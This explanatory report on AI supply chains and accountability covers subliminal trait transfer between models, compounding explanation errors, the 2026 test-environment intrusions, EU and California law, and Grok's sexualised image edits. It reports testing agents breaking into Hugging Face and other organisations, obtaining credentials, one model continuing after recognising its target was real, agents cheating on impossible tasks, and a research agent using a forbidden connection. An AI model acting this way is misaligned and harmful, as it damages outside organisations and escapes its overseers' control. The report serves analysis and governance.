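*B* and *A* are two narrow tables, *α* scales the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complex the correction can be. The open model Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Afterwards the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights directly. At rank 32, removing the system prompt used during training lowered the rate from 50.4% to 12.9%.

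Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect without LoRA, in a small model called Pythia. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data or designs. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control student, and by how much it typically rose in those cases:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
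|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different design | 14% | 2.5 |

Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, but it is much larger when the models share an origin. Other studies found no transfer between unrelated models. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters passed some of that skill to a student with the same base model through answers on other subjects. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as its control at 9.3%.

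The strength of the effect varies even when the models share an origin. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in the model Ministral and a large one in Qwen. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump, Qwen named him as its favourite politician in 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The researchers could not repeat the main GPT-4.1 experiments because the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues had used was no longer available.

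A trait can also persist beyond the first student model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down ten generations, each a fresh copy of Qwen trained on the previous generation's numbers. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers about animals, and the tenth in 21.1%. These rates may be higher than usual, because the researchers chose two of their three chains partly for how many usable numbers the teachers produced. Without the system prompt, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but its internal activity still showed traces of the preference, so a tester who read only its answers would have missed the preference.

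### The supply chain as a graph

Both experiments involve a single step between two models, whereas commercial products often combine many. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents such a product as a directed graph, *G* = (*V*, *E*). Each node in *V* is a component, such as a dataset or a model, and each arrow in *E* runs from a component to another built with it. In the paper's example, one company trains a language model and another fine-tunes it on two hospitals' records to make an app that summarises doctors' visits. Arrows run to the app from the original model and both hospitals' datasets.

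A developer usually knows which components feed directly into its own, and sometimes what went into those, but connections further back are hidden. Suppose one hospital, to protect its patients, supplied invented records written by the same language model that the app developer is fine-tuning. The dataset would then depend on the model without the developer knowing. Because subliminal learning is strongest between models with a shared origin, any odd trait in the hospital's copy of the model could pass to the app through harmless-looking records.

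Removing the trait would be difficult. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to ingredients blended into a soup, because fine-tuning mixes their effects and nobody can remove a single component afterwards. Control is also spread among several organisations. If the original developer changes its model, the app may behave differently, and the app's maker may be unable to reverse the change. Some graphs also contain loops, for example when a developer retrains a model on web articles written with the help of products built on that model.

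#### Explanations that lose accuracy

Hopkins and colleagues' first case study is about a hiring tool that uses other companies' models to read and score applications. The employer has to explain each decision, but can examine only its own part of the system. It therefore asks each supplier how much a small change in the input to the supplier's model would change the output, and multiplies the answers.

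Multiplying the companies' estimates compounds small errors. Suppose an extra year of experience raises a supplier's score by 2 points, and each of those points raises the final rating by 3, so the true effect on the rating is 6 points. If both companies' estimates are 10% too high, the employer calculates 2.2 × 3.3 = 7.26, which is 21% too high. With five companies in a row, the same error at each step would make the result 61% too high.

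The researchers proved a general version for random errors. In a chain of *d* models, the expected squared error of the final explanation can reach *C*^(*d*−1) times that of the first model's explanation, plus a further amount. The constant *C* depends on the models and on how noisy the estimates are. If *C* is 2, five models can multiply the initial squared error by 16. In simulations with small neural networks, the combined explanations diverged further from direct ones as the chains became longer or drew on more suppliers. The combined explanations also tended to require rejected applicants to change more to get a different decision.

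#### Upstream choices that limit later ones

The second case study asks what happens when the maker of a base model has already settled on a definition of fairness. The task was to tell land birds from water birds in photographs, without relying on whether the background showed land or water. Hopkins and colleagues trained base models to minimise

prediction error + *α* × unfairness

where a larger *α* makes fairness more important. They then fine-tuned these models with various fairness goals of their own, producing over 10,000 models in all.

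A downstream developer could undo the base model's fairness constraint, but only by doing worse on its other aims. The stronger the original constraint, the more accuracy the developer had to give up for a given level of fairness. The base model's definition of fairness affected this trade-off more than the developer's own did. Amsterdam could choose its own measure of fairness when it designed Smart Check, but a city that fine-tuned a supplier's model might find that the supplier's choices had made some measures harder to meet without losing accuracy.

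Ignoring fairness in a base model also constrains later developers, so this is not an argument against fair base models. The experiment used fairly small image classifiers, so the size of the effect in large language models remains unknown. In practice, developers need to know what a base model's maker optimised for, even when they plan to pursue a different goal.

### Parts that fail only together

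Components can also interact without any further training. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the word "cascade" for how each component's output alters what the next one does. In the paper's example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service reads all of this and predicts a mental health crisis. The company's server then passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a suitably serious reply, and the passing complaint becomes a formal case with a report on file.

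The undesirable property belongs to the combination of components, and it can arise without any of them malfunctioning. The database found relevant messages, and the language model followed the plan it received. The crisis service might have done well in its own tests, if its maker had tested it on single messages and not on a complaint combined with a week of late-night emails. The property first appears when somebody tests the parts together.

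Testing the whole chatbot could reveal the overreaction but might not show which component to change. It could also miss combinations that arise only in use. Neumann and Singh expect AI agents to make testing harder, because an agent may choose its tools while it works, so the supply chain can differ between tasks.

### Why each party sees only its neighbours

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain, in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. A company knows the suppliers and customers it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but often nobody beyond that. It signs contracts and exchanges data only with its direct suppliers and customers, who have little reason to describe their own arrangements. For example, some companies sell universities exam-monitoring software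 that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service. If the service recognises some groups poorly, the software will too, but the university may not know that Amazon is involved.

The horizon adds to the problem of many hands, because a company can't ask for an explanation from a contributor it has never heard of. It also undermines risk assessment because, as with the triage tool, the developer and the deployer each have only part of the information needed. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough to assess the risks reliably.

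A datasheet describes a dataset and a model card describes a model, but neither usually shows how the components connect. Two proposed remedies are to track data as it moves between companies and to require AI suppliers to check who their customers are and what they intend to do, as banks must.

### What to pass along

Each party could pass on three kinds of information to its neighbours. One is where the data came from. A supplier of generated data should name the model that wrote it, that model's base, and any instructions or fine-tuning the model received. Given the subliminal learning results, this is more useful than an assurance that someone has checked the content. A buyer who learns that its own model has the same base as the one that generated the data can look for another source, or test its model more thoroughly after training.

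A company that fine-tunes a model should record the base version, the examples, the method and the length of training, and pass on the same details for any earlier rounds of fine-tuning. It should record even small changes, because 6,000 examples were enough to alter GPT-4o's general behaviour. That is probably far less training than a company would have to do before EU law treated it as the provider of a new model.

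Test results should come with the questions, the instructions the model received, the scoring method and the failures. The tests should include subjects unrelated to the fine-tuning, since that is where emergent misalignment shows. The recipient still has to repeat the important tests in its own product, with questions its customers would ask. It should report any problems to its suppliers, who may have sold the same component to others.

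Such records are also necessary for remedying harms. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish between stopping, correcting, compensating for and preventing a harm. They observe that AI supply chains often have little documentation of who depends on whom. An app developer can stop a harm by switching off its app, but correcting it may require retraining a model that belongs to someone else.

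Cost is a reasonable objection to testing every combination of components, though keeping a record of a training run is cheap. An employer could avoid the errors in second-hand explanations by querying its suppliers' models directly, but each explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries, which could raise its bill by several orders of magnitude. A sensible compromise is to keep basic records for every component and test components together only for uses where a mistake could seriously hurt someone.

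Companies may also refuse because a full account of their data and methods would reveal trade secrets and help competitors copy a product. But the most useful facts are often less sensitive. A buyer can check for a shared base model without seeing any training data, and an independent tester can examine confidential details without publishing them. Secrecy can also serve safety. Neumann and Singh warn that revealing a product's safety instructions could help attackers get around them, and suggest controlled disclosure to selected parties.

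Publishing a model's weights helps because anyone can then inspect them, and most of the 2026 research on subliminal learning relied on open models. But inspectors can't tell from the weights where the training data came from, and an open model may be part of a product whose other components are closed. The developer also has no list of the people who downloaded the model. If someone later discovers an unwanted trait, the developer can add a warning to the download page, but companies that already have a copy may never see it.

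## Harm to outsiders during testing in the summer of 2026

An AI model can harm organisations that have never used it, even before it goes on sale. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had reached the internet during testing and entered other organisations' systems. In OpenAI's case, the agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In Anthropic's case, they entered the systems of three organisations.

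Both companies had been measuring how well their models could attack computers, partly to decide what safeguards to add before release. The tests used invented targets but harmed real organisations. The intruders at Hugging Face reached some internal datasets and several credentials, although the company found no tampering with its public models. In the most serious of Anthropic's three cases, the agents obtained credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's working data.

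Anthropic traced its cases to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The environment should have had no internet connection but did, which is a technical malfunction in the test set-up. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. That is fair for the open connection, but one of its models, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was real and continued. OpenAI put more weight on its models' habits of persisting with tasks that seemed impossible and looking for ways to cheat. Complex cheating had become more common during training. These undesirable properties originated in training and caused harm in testing.

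### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack through its own monitoring. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that the company had told law enforcement. The company did not know which model the agent used or who was running it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a review published on 26 August, one of its teams had already seen agents getting forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. An alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents, and the next day they made the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI notified the platform and made its role public on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on other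 services, and said it would continue to notify the owners of affected services directly.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the search began on 23 July and had found all three cases by the next day. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The earliest intrusions dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third.

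The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces EU rules on general-purpose models, later became involved. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent general questions to more than 30 AI companies. In October it followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal information requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

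By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

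### The research exemption and Article 55

It is disputed whether the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers these tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they are placed on the market or put into service. But Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce systemic risks "that may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models.

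The case for the exemption rests on the structure of the Act. Article 2 determines what the Act covers, so a duty in Article 55 cannot extend to an activity that Article 2 excludes. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) supports this reading, because it leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The word "development" in Article 55 still has a purpose on this reading, because it requires a company that releases a model to deal with risks introduced while building it, such as poisoned training data. This duty does not arise if the company never releases the model.

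Supporters of the wider reading can reply that Article 55 lists development as a source of risk separately from release and use. Under Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". The Act also requires developers to evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, as the European Commission noted in a July 2026 press release. It would be odd for a law to require potentially dangerous tests without also requiring the tester to protect outsiders. Bloomberg's sources similarly said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

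Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model, because Article 2(8) covers only activity before release. OpenAI's first account distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from a more capable "pre-release" model. Agents running on Sol copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption would not obviously apply to this test, though OpenAI could argue that it had tested a version with weaker refusals that no customer could use. For Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the answer depends largely on whether each run came before the model's release. The exemption is much harder to dispute for the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion and for the third Anthropic model, because both were internal research models that the companies did not intend to release.

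The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which Article 3(57) defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. An accidental escape does not fit this definition well. Although the agents acted on real systems, both companies intended their tests to stay inside a simulation.

Some of the dispute is about facts that the companies could supply, such as when each model reached the EU market and how the tested versions differed from the released ones. The Commission would also have to show a systemic risk "at Union level", which may be why it asked about organisations based in the EU. But only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding answer on how the two articles fit together, which it could do if the Commission fined one of the companies and the company appealed. Guidelines from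 the Commission would clarify its own position but would not bind the court, and an amendment to Article 2(8) would help only in future cases.

### California's rule on internal use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and depends less on whether a model has been released. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three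 months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

SB 53 therefore applies earlier than the AI Act does under the narrow reading, but only to very large harms. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The known harm from the summer's intrusions was far smaller.

The law's incident reports, normally due within 15 days, have similar limits. Most of the events that a developer must report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Even without such harm, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. OpenAI's agents got around controls in a test of hacking rather than deception, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report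 them. SB 53 also does not define "internal use", and a developer might argue that testing a model is different from using it.

OpenAI wrote a single compliance document for both laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. It covers models that the company has deployed externally, and internally deployed models only "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent oversight.

### Reviews between stages at OpenAI

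OpenAI's voluntary rules also used to focus on release. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* required sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models that reached the top level, "Critical". In August 2026, OpenAI called the original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

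On 18 November, OpenAI described a new arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk* with three stages: research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

Before staff can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security limits and how easily people can monitor it. Engineers also replay records of earlier programming work to see how the model behaves. The company calls the start of staff use a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Before release, OpenAI runs a wider set of tests and re-examines warnings raised during staff use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

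These reviews might not have prevented the July intrusion. The model mainly responsible was still in research and was never meant for release, so it might never have reached either review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed a check within the research stage that would require developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An episode that month supports the idea. On 20 September, a research agent sent questions to an outside chatbot over a connection it should not have had. Monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work.

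OpenAI also carries out the reviews itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that may provide some independent scrutiny: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assessors will work on site under agreed rules on publication and conflicts of interest. This gives them a closer view than a published report would, but they work there at OpenAI's invitation and have no legal right of access.

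### What testers, hosts and regulators need from one another

Rules that take effect at release suit products that can harm outsiders only after they are sold, but an AI agent that can break into other computers may do so during a test. Testing can be more dangerous than ordinary use, because testers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, also warns that risks now emerge during development.

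A developer and its testing partner need to agree explicitly on what a test environment connects to, and one of them has to check those connections before the test starts. Anthropic acknowledged that such a check, along with live monitoring, could have revealed the mistake sooner. Developers also need to pass warnings between their own teams, which OpenAI failed to do with the early signs in May.

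The host of an affected system needs to know which accounts and data the agents reached, and when. Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events without knowing whose agents had caused it. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Such access would help hosts more if developers arranged it before an attack. Hosts can help testers by keeping good logs and having a security contact who responds. Anthropic had not reached its third organisation three days after it first tried.

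Regulators need the dates of the test runs and releases, the risk assessments, the internal warnings and the locations of the affected organisations. They no longer have to rely on voluntary disclosure. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026.

In return, regulators could give developers one place to report incidents that happen before release, and help them contact victims who do not reply. They should also clarify whether such reports are compulsory. Until they do, a company that reports an incident may be supplying evidence for a case against itself, a risk that a competitor avoids by never searching its test records. A narrow duty to warn affected organisations promptly would reduce the competitor's advantage, and legislators could create one without first deciding how much of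 the AI Act applies to research.

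## Grok's image editing and harm from a feature that worked

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, harmed outsiders by doing what its users asked, whereas the AI agents in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests did things their developers had not intended. About half a year before those tests, on 29 December 2025, Musk's social media platform X offered its users a feature for altering photographs of real people. A user described the change in a few words, and Grok posted the result on X. According to The Independent, the feature could undress people, or put them in swimwear or sexual poses. The people in the photographs did not have to be Grok users or give their consent.

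### The restrictions and their gaps

At first Musk joined in, reposting generated pictures of himself and others in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. X initially held its users responsible. In a statement from its Safety account, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X threatened consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content.

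On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. Fewer people could then make such images, but subscribers still could. On 14 January X added technical blocks against undressing people. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* also lists a ban on editing real people into revealing clothes and a block on the feature in places where such edits are illegal.

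Some existing images stayed online after new ones were blocked. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit organisation, found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample of Grok's output were still on X on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that anyone with an image's direct address could still open it after the post was gone.

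The blocks were also incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June the magazine Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, while guides to getting around the restrictions circulated openly. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which summarises Wired's investigation, also reports that SpaceX, by then xAI's owner, had estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million. By September X controlled Grok more tightly but still failed to stop users from sharing child abuse material, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*.

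### How many images

Two analyses published in January estimated the number of sexualised images. The New York Times put it at 1.8 million images of women in nine days, which heise's *Analyses* describes as a conservative reading of the data. CCDH, which also included images of men and children, estimated about 3 million in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. The daily averages, 200,000 and about 273,000, are closer than the totals.

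CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's feature produced in that period, and sorted them with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, which CCDH scaled up to an estimated total of 3,002,712. CCDH also estimated that the feature produced 23,338 sexualised images of children, which implies about 101 in the sample.

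With a sample this large, chance could shift the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on so few images, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) treats this central estimate as a minimum when it refers to "at least" 23,000 images.

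The definition of "sexualised" matters more than the sampling error. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a sexual position, bodily fluids, or revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts and did not determine consent. The 3 million could therefore include an image in which a woman changed the colour of her own bikini. It is also not a count of victims, since one person may appear in hundreds of pictures. However, both analyses covered only images that Grok had generated publicly, so they leave out any that users made privately. The figures are good evidence that Grok published sexualised material on an enormous scale, but weaker evidence of how many people it harmed.

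### Whether anything malfunctioned

Until 14 January, Grok made the pictures that users requested and X published them as designed, so the harm did not depend on a malfunction. It is less clear whether Grok's compliance with these requests was an undesirable property, since that depends on whether xAI wanted it. Vergnolle argues that the company chose to remove Grok's safeguards or never to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. xAI had also advertised a "spicy" mode for making videos. The case therefore lies somewhere between what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls misuse and harm by design.

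After X banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes, each such image Grok produced counted as a failure of the new safeguard. As with the triage tool's contract, the classification changed because the specification did, although this made no difference to the person in the photograph.

The problem originated in design, when somebody decided to let Grok alter strangers' photographs and post the results. A tester could have found it with one photograph and one request. Internal documents cited by Vergnolle suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Even a team of two could have run that test, so a lack of staff explains the slow moderation better than it explains the launch.

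### What regulators could reach

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Ofcom, 2026). It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom's powers come from the Online Safety Act, which Parliament wrote mainly for services where users share content. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act covers only chatbots that let users interact with one another, search the web or produce pornography. On 3 February Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Ofcom could therefore investigate whether X had assessed and reduced the risk of sexual deepfakes spreading, but not whether xAI should have built the tool differently. According to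 MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026), the Act also limits what Ofcom can do about illegal images that people make with a standalone chatbot. Britain's privacy regulator is running its own investigation.

In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok from accounts they controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. This meant they didn't have to rely on X's description of its safeguards. In October, Ofcom reported that X had closed a gap that let some users see pornography without verifying their age. Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints, and began deciding whether X had broken the law.

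The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services and related systems. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because each of its three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026. According to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026), X is contesting a €120 million fine in court with the US government's support, but that fine concerns other breaches, including the design of X's blue checkmarks.

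A new prohibition in the AI Act took effect on 2 December. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), companies may not sell or use AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that providers also need adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they put a system on the market.

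Read literally, the first clause would leave out many of the pictures CCDH counted, because an adult in a bikini is not necessarily showing intimate parts or taking part in sexual activity. Enforcement has also barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people with AI were still accessible in the EU after the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

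Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. Firm enforcement of the Digital Services Act might well have been enough to deal with Grok on X. But the law's duty to assess systemic risks applies only to very large services, and that duty doesn't cover a small website built solely to undress people in images. The new prohibition fills that gap if it is enforced.

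### Safeguards in the model or changes around it

The Grok case bears on a wider dispute about where to reduce AI risks. Supporters of model-centred governance want to focus on the model by testing it, training it to refuse harmful requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. They argue that this is efficient because a safeguard in the model covers every later use. It also makes sense to block outputs that are harmful in themselves, such as sexual images of real people, before they are generated.

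Advocates of a sociotechnical approach start from the harm and look at everything that produces it, including the people, companies and laws around the model. They argue that making each component less hazardous may not reduce harm overall, since a determined user can trick the filter or move to another model. They also doubt that developers should manage risks alone. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued that a regulatory scheme needs four competencies: independence, representativeness, expertise and operational capacity. AI developers have the capacity and much of the technical expertise, but they aren't independent of their commercial interests, and they don't represent the people in the photographs.

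How much a model safeguard achieves depends partly on what users do when it refuses. Suppose that 10,000 users a day ask Grok to undress somebody, and a new filter blocks 95% of the requests. The daily total falls from 10,000 images to 2,400 if one in five blocked users succeeds on another website, but only to 8,100 if four in five do. Other tools were available, but the surge on X followed a feature that needed only a photograph and a few words, which suggests that many of its users were casual and would have given up after a refusal. An image made on an obscure website also has no audience until somebody posts it, whereas Grok published its images immediately.

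The model-centred side has the stronger argument about the first publication of these images. Grok was making about 290 images a minute, so if a moderator needed ten seconds for each, X would have needed about 49 moderators working at any moment. X could have hired them, but the images would already have been public, and the moderators could not have told from an image whether the person in it had consented.

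A filter can't detect whether the person in a picture has consented either. xAI could avoid the problem with a blanket rule against putting real people in revealing clothes, but that would also block edits for a swimwear shop whose models have agreed to them. Deciding what such a rule should cover requires knowing how these images hurt people. A developer thinking mainly of nudity, for example, might allow an edit that humiliates a woman by removing the headscarf she always wears in public. Organisations that work with victims are better placed to notice this harm.

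Outside organisations also have tools that a developer lacks. StopNCII and Take It Down, two services run by non-profits, store digital fingerprints of intimate images that people have reported. Platforms can compare uploads with these fingerprints and block copies. This would have helped with pictures that users saved from X and posted again, but not with the original edits, because each was a new image with no stored fingerprint.

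Cleaning the training data would have given only limited protection. In 2024 several AI companies promised the White House that they would remove nude images from the training data for certain models. A model trained this way may be worse at depicting nudity, but it can still learn to put a classmate in a bikini from the ordinary pictures of people and bikinis that remain in the data.

The case also shows that a broad sociotechnical assessment is of little use if the company can decide what to leave out. The Digital Services Act already does much of what advocates of the sociotechnical approach want, since it requires platforms to consider the design of the whole service and how people use it. Yet X left Grok out of its reports, and nobody outside the company made it include Grok before the images appeared.

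Advocates of the sociotechnical approach make four recommendations to policymakers. The first is to map the technical and organisational components behind a particular harm. Here, such a map would have covered Grok and X together, which X's risk reports did not. The second is to have deployers assess specific uses instead of every conceivable risk. Letting any user alter a stranger's photograph and publish the result is a specific use, and much easier to assess than the risks of a general chatbot. The third is to require companies to involve outsiders with relevant expertise, or at least give them an incentive to. The fourth is to fund the research and shared infrastructure, such as fingerprint databases, that those outsiders depend on. The last two would have improved the rules for Grok and the removal of copies, but none of the four replaces a working block in the product.

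### What each party could have done

Each contributor could have reduced the harm at some stage, but none could have dealt with all of it:

| Contributor | Decision that could have reduced the harm | What it could not do alone |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | At design or testing, make Grok refuse sexualised edits of real people | Delete posts on X or judge consent from a photograph |
| X | At release, keep edited images private or delay the feature | Stop people from making the images elsewhere |
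| Users | In operation, refrain from making or sharing the images | Change what the feature allowed others to do |
| Apple and Google | In operation, suspend the apps until the blocks worked | Stop people from using the websites |
| Regulators | Before release, insist that X's risk reports cover Grok | Change the product themselves |
| People in the photographs | After publication, report images and confirm that they had not consented | Prevent publication or find every copy |

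X's decision to combine image generation with public posting deserves as much attention as the model. xAI originally made Grok as a chatbot assistant, and CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* points out that embedding it in X gave its deepfakes a much wider audience. If Grok had returned each picture privately, users would have had to choose to post it, and some still would have. That extra step might have deterred people who were joining in a joke, but it would not have stopped users who wanted a picture for themselves or meant to blackmail somebody with it.

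App stores control how most people get software on their phones. In January, campaigners called for Apple and Google to remove the apps. On 2 December, the European Commission asked both companies and Meta how they prevent apps that make non-consensual sexual images from spreading on their platforms, according to Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026). Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026) adds that the Commission wants to know how the companies assess the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Two weeks earlier, American senators had questioned technology companies about such apps in app stores and advertisements, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026).

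Removing an app whose only purpose is to undress people doesn't affect users of other apps. Removing X would cut millions of people off from its app because of one feature, and would give the two companies that run the app stores considerable power over public debate. A deadline, with suspension if the feature still worked afterwards, would have been more proportionate. Payment companies and search engines have more influence over the websites than app stores do. In 2024, some payment companies also promised the White House that they would help restrict payment services for businesses that sell such images, and Microsoft promised to test removing known copies of the images from its search results.

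The people in the photographs carried the heaviest burden and had the least control. Only they could say for certain that they had not consented, but they usually had to find the picture first. The American Take It Down Act of 2025, which is separate from the service of the same name, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or fake, and requires platforms to have a process for removing them when a victim asks. This gives victims a remedy, but individual requests could not keep up with 273,000 sexualised images a day.

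### Whether sharing the work blurs responsibility

A common objection to spreading tasks so widely is that everyone can then wait for somebody else to act. This happened to some extent in the Grok case. X blamed its users, its risk reports left out the chatbot, and Ofcom could not pursue xAI, which had made it. Making app stores, payment companies and charities responsible too gives X and xAI more parties to blame.

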